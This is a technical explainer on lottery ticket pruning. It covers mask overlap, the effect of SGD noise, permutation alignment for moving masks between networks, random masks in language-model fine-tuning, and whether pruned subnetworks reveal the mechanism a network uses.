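The formula assumes that every layer keeps the same share of its weights, but pruning often leaves some layers much sparser than others. Suppose a network has two layers of equal size, and both masks keep 30% of the first and 3.6% of the second, or 16.8% overall. Even if the positions of the kept weights within each layer are unrelated, the masks overlap by about 16% instead of the 9% the formula predicts. A fair baseline has to use the same layer proportions as the real masks.

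### The same starting weights with different SGD noise

In *Studying the Consistency and Composability of Lottery Ticket Pruning Masks*, Movva, Carbin and Frankle (2021) trained several copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from the same random weights but with different data orders. The masks found by magnitude pruning were not much more similar than chance. They overlapped significantly more when the copies shared their first few epochs of training.

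The full ResNet-20 becomes stable after about five epochs, so its masks start to agree at roughly the same time as its runs start to end in the same linearly connected region. The two runs may then be using the same weights for the same purposes, but the order of the weights by size may also have less time to change after the copies separate. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, found that most large changes in this order happen in the first few epochs, when some of the smallest weights become some of the largest and vice versa. The order had not settled after one epoch, and they suspected that smaller changes later in training still affect the quality of the mask.

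A mask can work with a different data order even if it overlaps little with the masks found in other runs. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues tested the stability of each subnetwork by training two copies with the same mask but different data orders. Their results show that a mask works with new SGD noise from any rewind point where IMP works, whether or not a separate IMP run would have found the same mask.

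### The same starting weights with a different pruning method

Paganini and Forde trained LeNet on handwritten digits from identical starting weights and pruned it with several methods. Some methods removed individual weights, and others removed whole input channels, meaning all the weights in a layer that apply to the same channel. Each round removed 20% of what remained in every layer and reset the surviving weights to their values at step 0.

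Different ways of choosing channels gave similar accuracies, but the masks had little or no overlap. Paganini and Forde conclude that one network can contain several winning tickets. These masks are weak evidence for that, because many of the subnetworks were not matching. After ten rounds, removing the channels with the smallest weights gave about 82% accuracy, little better than the 79% from removing random channels. Removing the smallest individual weights gave 96.5%. Unrelated masks would also have shown some of the fall in overlap.

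They had better evidence from comparing two methods, resetting the surviving weights after each round and continuing to train them. They call the second method fine-tuning, but it was effectively learning-rate rewinding because they used a constant learning rate and trained for 30 epochs in every round. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but their masks differed significantly, and the difference grew with the number of rounds. Resetting the weights tended to remove whole rows of filters that take input from unimportant channels, even though the method could remove any weight. Continued training did not produce this pattern.

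*Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation* provides an even clearer contrast. McDermott and Parhi report that the distilled and IMP masks were nearly independent, though they give no overlap figure. They looked for a pattern distinguishing the two kinds of mask and found none, and the weights that each method removed had the same distribution of starting magnitudes. ResNet-18 was about equally accurate with either kind of mask, so nearly unrelated sets of connections can train about equally well from the same weights, though not to the full network's accuracy at high sparsity.

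Paul and colleagues combined masks from learning-rate rewinding with early weights and found that a mask from one method can also work with another, so a given set of starting weights has no single correct mask.

### Why a mask fails on new starting weights

A mask usually stops working if the network starts from new random weights, as the random reinitialization control has shown since 2018. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) treats a winning ticket as a specific combination of a mask and weights. One reason a mask fails with new weights is that the hidden units in a layer have no fixed order. Two networks can learn the same units in different places, so a mask made for one can remove the wrong connections from the other.

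A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how this happens. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its two weights and adds the results, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. Only one input is non-zero at a time, and the network's task is to return that input if it is positive and zero if it is negative.

| | Unit 1, input 1 | Unit 1, input 2 | Unit 2, input 1 | Unit 2, input 2 |
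|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, starting weights | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Run A, trained weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run A, mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run B, starting weights | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Run B, trained weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run B, mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In run A, unit 1 learns to pass on input 1 and unit 2 learns to pass on input 2. In run B, they learn the opposite roles. The trained networks compute the same function, but their masks share no positions, compared with the 33% overlap expected by chance.

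Applying A's mask to B's starting weights leaves only −0.1 and −0.2. Each unit then responds only to negative inputs, for which the correct output is zero, so training shrinks both weights to zero and the network never learns the task. Swapping the two units in A's mask makes it identical to B's mask, so it keeps 0.4 and 0.5 and training succeeds.

### Aligning two networks

Permutation alignment searches for the reordering that makes one network's hidden units correspond as closely as possible to another's. Changing the order of the units in one layer also changes the order of the inputs to the next, so the weights of both layers have to move. If *W*ᵢ is the weight matrix of layer *i* and *P*ᵢ is the matrix that reorders its units, the new weights are

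*W*ᵢ′ = *P*ᵢ*W*ᵢ*P*ᵢ₋₁ᵀ.

The factor on the right reorders the inputs to match the previous layer, so the network computes the same function as before. The same formula reorders a mask without changing how many weights it keeps in each layer.

A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, far too many to try. One of the two common ways to find a good order is activation matching, which compares the units' outputs on training images. Suppose unit 1 of network A has correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 with units 1 and 2 of network B, and A's unit 2 has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Keeping the order gives a total of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and swapping the units gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the method swaps them. For larger layers, a standard algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total.

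Weight matching compares the weights instead. This is harder because the best order for one layer depends on the order of the neighbouring layers. The usual algorithm improves one layer at a time, in random sequence, until nothing changes, but it may miss the best solution. If either method fails to remove the barrier between two networks, a better reordering may still exist.

### Moving a mask to another network

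Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, tested whether alignment makes masks reusable. They trained two full VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, then aligned the trained networks by reordering neurons. The reordering reduced the error barrier between the networks from about 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8. It worked about as well for pairs of earlier checkpoints from the two runs. It also reduced the barriers between the subnetworks that IMP produced from each network, and by more than weight matching applied directly to the sparse networks.

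They then reordered the first network's IMP masks, applied them to the second network's rewound weights and trained the resulting subnetworks. The subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy with as little as 6.8% of its weights, the fraction left after twelve rounds of IMP. Pruning the second network in one shot stopped working at a lower sparsity. Without reordering, the masks failed at every sparsity.

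The failure at low sparsity is surprising, because in Frankle and colleagues' 2020 experiments even randomly pruned VGG-16 subnetworks matched with 16.8% of their weights. The two studies used different training recipes and normalization, and their standards for matching may also have differed. The success at 6.8% is more informative, because random pruning had failed in the 2020 experiments with many more weights remaining. It shows that the two networks can use the same pattern of connections after alignment. But a reordered mask can work without being the mask that IMP would have found in the second network, so this test does not measure how many positions the two masks would share.

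One reordering can align several related networks. Sharma and colleagues copied both VGG-16 networks partway through training and trained each copy with new SGD noise. Once the networks were stable, at about epoch 5, the reordering computed for the original pair also aligned the copies. Sharing reorderings worked less well for unrelated networks. When they aligned two networks separately to a third, the barrier between the first two was much higher than after direct alignment, although it shrank as the networks became wider. So there is not yet a standard order for comparing the masks of many independent runs.

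The stability of a network does not determine whether it can be aligned with another. Sharma and colleagues found that alignment sometimes failed for networks that were stable from step 0, possibly because of the limits of the matching algorithm. They also found that it sometimes worked for unstable networks, so stability from step 0 is not necessary for alignment.

### How much accuracy alignment recovers

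Adnan and colleagues tested mask transfer on more networks and found smaller benefits. Their method has four steps.

1. Train two full networks, A and B, from different random weights.
2. Use activation matching to find the reordering that aligns A with B.
3. Find a mask for A with IMP and reorder it in the same way.
4. Rewind B to an earlier epoch, apply the reordered mask and train.

They also corrected for variance collapse when checking the barrier between the aligned networks.

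On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-20 with 10% of its weights reached 91.15% accuracy with A's mask and A's rewound weights, compared with 92.76% for the full network. With B's weights, accuracy was 88.68% for the original mask and 89.38% for the reordered one. Moving the mask to B's weights lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and reordering it recovered 0.7 of them. Both versions of the mask keep the same number of weights in each layer, so this gain must come from the positions of the weights.

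Alignment worked better in wider networks. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for ResNet-20 networks that keep 10% of their weights. The "Own" column uses A's mask with A's weights, and the other columns use B's weights.

| Width | Own, epoch 0 | Reordered, epoch 0 | Unaligned, epoch 0 | Own, epoch 50 | Reordered, epoch 50 | Unaligned, epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.45 | 88.59 | 88.47 | 91.44 | 89.84 | 88.99 |
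| 4 times | 94.43 | 93.97 | 93.79 | 95.56 | 95.04 | 94.27 |
| 8 times | 94.96 | 95.05 | 95.05 | 96.00 | 95.87 | 95.44 |
| 16 times | 95.59 | 95.58 | 95.37 | 96.18 | 96.17 | 95.70 |

With rewinding to epoch 50, alignment recovered about 35% of the lost accuracy at the standard width and nearly all of it at 16 times the width. Adnan and colleagues attribute the greater recovery in wider networks to better alignment, since the barrier between the two aligned full networks also falls as width increases.

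Spare capacity probably helps too. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many weights, so a tenth of them is still more than the whole standard network has. At the greatest width, even the unaligned mask loses only half a point, which leaves little to recover. On a harder test, CIFAR-100 with 3% of the weights, the share that alignment recovered rose from 45% at the standard width to 64% at 16 times the width, which still left a clear gap.

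The type of network also matters. A standard-width VGG-11 that kept 10% of its weights and was rewound to epoch 50 reached 91.01% accuracy with the reordered mask, 91.08% with the original mask and weights, and 89.80% without alignment. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' good results on VGG-16.

On ImageNet, alignment recovered only 1.6 of the roughly 6 points lost by using another network's mask. A ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights, rewound to epoch 25 of 80, reached 70.74% accuracy with its own mask, 66.37% with a reordered mask from another network and 64.77% with an unaligned one. Adnan and colleagues suggest that the alignment was poor, because they compared activations on only a small part of the training set, and a substantial barrier remained between the aligned full networks. A better alignment might recover more of the loss, but it is not known whether it would recover all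 of it. The two networks may also have learned units that do not correspond one to one, in which case no reordering could make the mask fit perfectly.

### Late rewinding and the cost of a second network

Reordering the mask does not remove the need for late rewinding. When the weights were rewound to epoch 0, reordering improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most about 0.2 points at any width. The reordered mask keeps weights in the right positions for the solution that B reached in full training, but sparse training from B's random initial weights may not lead back to that solution.

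At the standard width, A's own subnetwork had gained most of the benefit of rewinding by epoch 5, where it reached 91.27%. The reordered mask on B's weights improved more slowly as the rewind point moved later, from 89.09% at epoch 5 to 89.97% at epoch 25. Perhaps an imperfectly aligned mask needs a starting point closer to the final solution. The unaligned mask gained only about half a point from late rewinding, and with 3% of the weights remaining it became slightly worse at the latest rewind points.

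The best subnetworks in Adnan and colleagues' *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* therefore start from weights taken after the full network has trained for many epochs, rather than from random initialization. The method also requires training B to the end before alignment, and by then a researcher could prune B directly.

The saving comes from skipping B's pruning rounds. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a full training run took 200 epochs, and IMP needed about ten further rounds of 50 epochs each to prune the network to 10% of its weights. Reusing one mask for several networks could therefore save compute, but every new set of random weights still requires another full network.

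Adnan and colleagues also aligned A with an earlier checkpoint of B, which would reduce the training B needs. How early the checkpoint can be depends on the matching method. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, weight matching failed to align VGG-16 checkpoints from before about epoch 80. Weight matching relies on large weights, many of which appear only later in training. Removing the smallest weights before matching made no difference, while removing random ones made the alignment worse.

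Adnan and colleagues wanted to explain why masks fail on new weights, not to reduce the compute that training requires. Their results support misaligned units as part of the explanation, since reordering the mask alone improves accuracy. For narrow ResNets and ImageNet, however, most of the accuracy loss remains unexplained.

### Whether a mask can fix the order of the units

In principle, a mask could make alignment unnecessary by making units no longer interchangeable, for example by connecting one unit only to inputs 1 and 4 and another only to inputs 2 and 3. The same units might then develop the same roles in two runs with the same mask, even if the runs start from different random weights.

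*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) found that masks which set weights to zero usually don't have this effect. The inputs to a layer tend to be correlated, so a unit cut off from one input can often get the same information from others.

They illustrate this with two signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, spread over four inputs:

(*s*₁, ε*s*₁, *s*₂, ε*s*₂).

The first unit reads inputs 1 and 4, and the second reads inputs 2 and 3. If ε is 1, both units can read either signal equally easily, so they can swap roles without any disadvantage. If ε is 0.1, the first unit needs a weight of 10 to read *s*₂ at full strength, but the second needs a weight of only 1. Training tends to favor small weights, especially with weight decay, so the second unit will usually learn *s*₂. If ε is 0, the first unit can't read *s*₂ at all.

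They tested the idea by training fully connected networks on handwritten digits in independent runs with the same random mask. A high barrier remained between the trained networks, and alignment lowered it about as well as for ordinary networks. The runs therefore placed similar units in different positions despite sharing a mask.

Units took consistent positions when the masked weights had large, fixed random values instead of zero. The barrier was then low without alignment in fully connected networks, and to some extent in ResNets. But these fixed weights restrict what the units can learn, and IMP does not use them.

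A mask of zeros did work on artificial data that depended on only a few inputs. The data contained two random numbers, each copied to between one and ten of 20 inputs, and the mask kept each connection with a probability of 15%. With one copy, a unit has a 15% chance of receiving a given number, so different units receive different information. With ten copies, the chance is about 80%, so most units can use either number. The barrier was low with one copy and high with many.

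An IMP mask might restrict the units more than the random masks that Bürgin and colleagues used, because it is based on what the units have learned. But Evci and colleagues found a barrier between a pruned network and networks trained with its mask from new random weights, which suggests that this restriction is not enough either. Aligning the units before transferring a mask therefore still seems necessary.

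### Random masks for fine-tuning language models

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) report that completely random masks can work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems or a sorting task. Each mask let training change only a random 1% of the weights. Nearly all of the 20 masks matched or beat fine-tuning every weight.

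The researchers chose the masks at random, so the average Jaccard overlap between them was 0.5%, as the chance formula predicts for *p* = 1%. Almost any mask worked. Performance stayed close to that of full fine-tuning with as little as 0.05% of the weights and dropped sharply at 0.01%. Sparse training also needed a much higher learning rate and collapsed more often.

Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that each step of this kind of fine-tuning changes the model's behavior only slightly, and that a few directions in weight space are enough to produce the change. They estimated that about 44 directions accounted for most of the gradient variation in one of the smaller models. If each direction involves weights spread throughout the model, a random set of several million weights can produce nearly the same changes as the full set.

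These masks do a different job from the ones in IMP. A pruned network uses only *m* ⊙ *W*, so a weight outside the mask is zero. Here, if *V* contains the pretrained weights and *U* the changes made during fine-tuning, the model uses

*V* + *m* ⊙ *U*.

The weights outside the mask keep their pretrained values and still contribute to every answer. A random 1% of the weights is therefore enough to adjust a model that already works, while a pruned network has to perform the whole task with the weights that remain. Adewuyi and colleagues cite earlier work on image tasks in which random sparse subnetworks did worse than those found by iterative pruning.

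## What stability shows about the structure of a pruned network

Some researchers prune a network to understand how it works. If a tenth of the connections can do the task, those connections may show how the network does it. But nearly unrelated masks can work on the same starting weights, so which connections survive a pruning run may be partly due to chance. Before treating the surviving connections as an explanation, a researcher needs to know whether another run would reproduce only the accuracy, or also the predictions on individual images, the mechanism behind those predictions, or the connections themselves.

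### How the four can come apart

A very small network can recover its accuracy and predictions while its mechanism and connections change. Suppose it has to tell boats from cars. The input *s* is 1 for a boat-shaped object and −1 for a car-shaped one. The input *g* is 1 if the background is water and −1 if it is road. The network has weights *a* and *b* and outputs *as* + *bg*, and the correct answer is *s*. In the training pictures, boats are always on water and cars are always on roads, so *s* = *g* and the squared-error loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1.

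Every training picture changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, so the weight that starts larger also ends larger. The table shows two random starts at each step: training, pruning the smaller weight, resetting the other and retraining.

| Starting weights (*a*, *b*) | Trained weights | Weights after pruning and retraining | Full network's output for a boat on a road | Pruned network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
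| (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | −0.2 | −1 |

On ordinary pictures, all four trained networks give the same correct outputs. The two pruned networks share no connections, and one uses only the shape while the other uses only the background. There is still no barrier between them, because *a* + *b* = 1 everywhere on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

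Both starts are also perfectly stable, since SGD noise can't change the difference between *a* and *b*. A researcher who repeated the first run with new data orders would get the same mask every time and might conclude that this kind of network recognizes boats by their shape. Repeating it with new starting weights could lead to the opposite conclusion. The pruned network is also a poor guide to the full one, which used both cues.

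### Agreement on individual images

Two copies of a subnetwork make more similar predictions when the subnetwork is stable. Frankle and colleagues counted the CIFAR-10 test images that two copies of a ResNet-20 subnetwork classified differently. The copies disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 images when rewound to step 0, where the subnetwork is unstable, and on about 350 when rewound to step 1,000, where it is stable.

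Some of that drop comes from higher accuracy, because two networks that make fewer mistakes have fewer opportunities to disagree. Each unstable copy misclassified about 1,100 images, so the two could have disagreed on at most 2,200, and they disagreed on half that many. Each stable copy misclassified about 850, so the maximum was 1,700, and they disagreed on only 350, or 21% of it. At least 675 of each stable copy's 850 mistakes must therefore be on images that the other copy also misclassified. For the unstable copies, that minimum is only 550 of 1,100.

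The table compares these results with those of Adnan and colleagues, who also used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Networks compared | Study | Weights remaining | Mean accuracy | Images classified differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mask and weights, unstable | Frankle and colleagues | 16.8% | About 89% | About 11% |
| Same mask and weights, stable | Frankle and colleagues | 16.8% | About 91.5% | About 3.5% |
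| Same mask and rewound weights | Adnan and colleagues | 10% | 91.2% | 3.5% |
| Separately pruned, with different masks | Adnan and colleagues | 10% | 91.1% | 9.3% |
| Same mask, reordered to fit different weights | Adnan and colleagues | 10% | 89.4% | 10.7% |

The two studies used different training recipes and sparsities but found the same 3.5% disagreement rate for retrained subnetworks with late rewinding. Two unstable copies of a single subnetwork disagree about as often as networks with different masks, partly because the unstable copies are less accurate. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-20 four times as wide, retrained copies disagreed on 11.7% of images and separately pruned networks on 25.9%.

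Combining the networks' predictions confirms that retrained copies make many of the same mistakes. An ensemble of five retrained copies was only 0.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than its average member, while an ensemble of five separately pruned networks gained 2.2 points.

The networks in the last row of the table have the same pattern of connections once their units are in corresponding order, yet their predictions differ as often as those of networks with separately found masks. Imperfect alignment and lower accuracy probably explain some of this difference. Even so, we can't conclude that two networks treat individual images the same way just because they have the same connections.

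High agreement is also limited evidence that two pruned networks share a mechanism. In the boat example, the two networks agree on every ordinary picture but give opposite answers for a boat on a road. When two cues almost always occur together, agreement on ordinary test images can't show whether the networks rely on the same one.

### What a barrier says about mechanism

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) calls two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of input attributes. A network is invariant to an attribute, such as the background, if changing only that attribute does not raise the loss.

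They tested this on ResNet-18 by adding a small box to each CIFAR-10 picture, at a position that depended on the picture's class. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the box, and its accuracy fell sharply when they moved the boxes at random. A network trained without boxes was unaffected. There was a barrier on the straight line between the two networks, even after permutation alignment, though they easily found a curved path of low loss.

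Lubana and colleagues conclude, from a theoretical analysis and experiments of this kind, that two networks with a barrier between them use different mechanisms, unless the barrier is due to a symmetry of the architecture. The exception is needed because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the earlier two-weight example compute the same function despite the barrier between them. The converse does not follow, since the boat example shows that networks without a barrier between them can also use different mechanisms.

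The proviso makes even the proven direction hard to apply. Two ResNet-50 runs that differ only in SGD noise from step 0 have a very high barrier between them. They may rely on different attributes of the images, or they may have similar units in different orders that the alignment method failed to match. A barrier that remains after alignment is therefore a reason to look for a difference in mechanism, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

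The definition is also coarser than what most people mean by a mechanism. It counts two networks as similar if both ignore the background and respond to the shape, even if they compute the shape in entirely different ways and a diagram of one network's connections would be wrong for the other.

### Language models that generalize differently

Barriers sometimes correspond to differences that a person can describe. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied unpruned copies of BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in data order and in the random initial weights of the final classification layer.

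Such models can do well by only checking whether two sentences share words. A model that uses this shortcut would wrongly infer "the driver thanked the nurse" from "the nurse thanked the driver". The copies performed similarly on ordinary test data but differently on a diagnostic test made of such pairs. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst copies on this test and measured the loss between them. Copies within each group were well connected, but a barrier tended to separate copies that used the shortcut from those that did not.

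They grouped all the copies by a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two networks. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 1. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.3 because of the bump between the two low points. Grouping the copies by this gap on ordinary data predicted their scores on the diagnostic test much better than the sharpness of the loss around each copy did. Copies near the middle of a group stayed in it as training continued, so more training would probably not have changed their strategy.

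A flat line is therefore evidence, though incomplete, that two models generalize in the same way, at least on this task. The groups differed in how their models handled word overlap and grammatical structure, but group membership poorly predicted whether a model used another shortcut, which accepts any second sentence that appears as an unbroken sequence of words within the first. Connected models can thus share one strategy but differ in another. The barrier between groups might also partly reflect their somewhat different accuracy on ordinary data.

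### Connected networks that differ on examples

Connected image classifiers can differ too. A 2022 study included in Yunis's *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained many copies of a network from one early state instead of only two. When the copies separated late enough in training, random weighted averages of them almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy. The copies were therefore corners of a large, high-dimensional region of good networks.

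Yunis then counted the training images that every copy in a region classified correctly. For networks that did not fit the training set perfectly, this count was well below the number that a typical copy classified correctly, and it was lower still across several regions. The copies reached similar accuracy partly by getting different images right.

This measure exaggerates the difference between any two copies, because the set of images that all copies get right shrinks as the number of copies grows. If ten networks are each right on 90% of images and make their mistakes independently, all ten are right on only 35%. Some of these experiments used hundreds of copies. Disagreement between pairs, as in the ResNet-20 table, better measures how similar two networks are. But the result shows that a region without barriers can contain many different functions, so being in that region can't identify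 a single mechanism.

### Structure that recurs in different positions

Even if two masks have few positions in common, the connections they keep may form the same kind of pattern. In an image network, for example, each hidden unit might keep only the inputs from one small patch of the picture. In another run, the patches and the units they feed might be different. The masks would then hardly overlap, but both networks would combine neighbouring pixels. That description could be correct for every run, while a claim about particular connections would hold for only one.

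The same patterns in a weight matrix can also survive when different sets of weights are removed. A matrix combines several patterns of different strengths, each connecting a mixture of inputs to a mixture of outputs. These mixtures are the matrix's singular vectors. Suppose a layer has four inputs, four outputs and 16 weights equal to 1. One mask keeps two neighbouring weights in each row, shifting one position to the right with each row and wrapping around at the end. A second mask keeps the other eight weights, so the masks have no overlap, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Yet the strongest pattern is the same in both pruned matrices, connecting an equal mixture of the four inputs to an equal mixture of the four outputs.

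Yunis found that real networks behave somewhat like this. In a VGG network, magnitude pruning preserved many more of the strongest singular vectors than random pruning that kept the same number of weights in each layer. It preserved them well in early layers and poorly in deeper ones. Copies with no barrier between them also shared a few of their strongest singular vectors. Copies that had not shared their early training did not have these vectors in common and had a barrier between them, even when the rest of their training used the same data order.

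These measurements suggest that a stable network keeps its strongest patterns more reliably than its individual weights. However, they are correlations, and they would miss patterns that two networks share if their units are ordered differently.

Small arithmetic tasks would allow a more direct test. Yunis describes earlier work that used only a transformer's final weights to recover its method for modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. In such a network, a few strong patterns came to dominate the weight matrices when the network began to solve new examples. A researcher could run IMP on several of these networks and check whether the known method survives, instead of guessing what the remaining connections do.

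### Pruning a model without retraining it

IMP retrains the remaining weights after every round, so it changes the network it is meant to explain. Research on language models often avoids this by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting a mask to find a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough to produce one behavior.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, masked the parts of a model at several scales, from whole layers to single neurons. For each input, they also ran a version with the important information changed, and replaced the signals of the masked parts with signals from that version. If *h* is a part's normal signal, *h*′ is its signal for the changed input and *m* is its mask value, the model uses

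*mh* + (1 − *m*)*h*′.

During the search, *m* can take any value between 0 and 1, and afterwards each part is either kept or replaced. Haider and colleagues argue that setting signals to zero puts the model in an unusual state, so the search may find a new way to do the task instead of the one the model normally uses. This concern applies more strongly to IMP, which sets weights to zero and then trains the remaining weights to compensate.

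They repeated the search five times on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using new random starting values for the mask each time. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ana". The circuits found were similar, and their attention heads, the parts that move information between words, were highly consistent across searches. The circuit they examined in detail kept 58 of 512 heads.

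Haider and colleagues don't report an overlap score or the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 58 heads would overlap by about 6%. Nearly all the heads were in six of the 16 layers, so a fairer baseline is about 17%. Their plots suggest much closer agreement than that.

The result shows that the search method is repeatable for this model and this task. All five searches examined the same weights, so the result does not show whether another training run would produce the same circuit.

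This type of mechanism may recur more widely. Some heads in the Llama circuit promoted the correct name and others suppressed the repeated one, and researchers had earlier found heads with similar roles in GPT-2 by hand. Because the two models have different architectures and training data, the similarity is in what the heads do, not in their locations or weights.

### Surviving parts and important parts

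Even in a fixed model, a part that survives pruning need not be important. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared three language models before and after pruning, without retraining them. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They counted a feature as surviving if the pruned model's dictionary contained a close match.

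Switching off features one at a time changed the model's predictions over 64 texts by about the same amount for the 100 features with the best matches as for the 100 with the worst. The features that survived pruning were therefore no more important to the output than those it had apparently destroyed.

The autoencoders used to identify features were themselves unstable. When Borobia and colleagues trained two on the same model from different random seeds, fewer than 4% of the features matched closely. Between the original and a lightly pruned model, 50% to 80% matched. They attribute the higher match rate to real similarity between the models, but they used a single reference seed for those comparisons. If both autoencoders started from the same random weights, the shared start alone could have produced many of the matches. Training the autoencoders for the original and pruned models from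 different seeds would show how much of the matching comes from the models.

### Checks for a claim about structure

Suppose a researcher prunes a ResNet-20 to 10% of its weights and finds a small group of connections that seems to detect wheels and help recognize cars. The following checks would show how far this finding generalizes.

1. Intervene on the group. For pictures of cars, replace its signals with those from similar pictures without wheels, and compare the effect with that of random groups of the same size in the same layers. If only the chosen group makes the network miss cars, the subnetwork uses it to recognize them. If nothing changes, the group may be irrelevant, or another part may do the same job. Repeating the intervention in the full network shows whether the mechanism existed before pruning or appeared during retraining.

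2. Retrain the subnetwork with new SGD noise, keeping the mask and the rewound weights. If every copy has a wheel detector that passes the intervention test, the claim applies to this subnetwork and not only to one training run. Disagreement on about 3.5% of images would be normal for a stable subnetwork of this kind, while 10% would suggest that the copies have little more in common than separately pruned networks. This check can't show that the connections recur, because the mask forces every copy to have the same ones.

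3. Measure the barrier between the copies. A flat line places them in the same linearly connected region and makes a shared mechanism more likely. The researcher should also test them on pictures with the wheels covered. If one copy loses much more accuracy than the other, they rely on wheels to different degrees, however flat the line is. A barrier that remains after alignment is a reason to compare the copies' mechanisms directly.

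4. Run all the pruning rounds again from the same rewind point with new SGD noise. Two unrelated masks at this sparsity overlap by about 5%, or more if some layers are much sparser than others. An overlap well above the layer-by-layer baseline would mean that the early training state favors certain connections. An overlap near the baseline, with equal accuracy, would mean that the mask is one of several that work, and the researcher should not attach meaning to individual connections.

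5. Repeat the whole procedure from new random weights and align the units before comparing masks. If the overlap rises from 5% to 20% after alignment, the networks have part of their wiring in common, in different positions. If it stays at 5%, the researcher should check the barrier between the aligned full networks. A high barrier means that the alignment may have failed, so the low overlap is inconclusive.

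6. Look for wheel detectors in these new networks and intervene on them too. If they all have one, the researcher can say that networks trained this way tend to recognize cars by their wheels, even if the connections differ. If only some do, wheel detection is one of several mechanisms that this training can produce.

The alignment in step 5 should come from the full networks' signals or weights, because choosing the order that makes the masks most similar inflates the overlap. Suppose two networks each have two units, and every unit keeps one of two inputs at random. On average, 50% of corresponding units keep the same input. Choosing the better of the two possible orders raises this to 62.5%, although the masks are unrelated. If a researcher aligns the masks directly, the random baseline masks must be aligned the same way.

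The intervention comes first because it requires little compute and no new training. Steps 4 to 6 take many rounds of pruning, which are worth running only if the subnetwork uses the connections in question.
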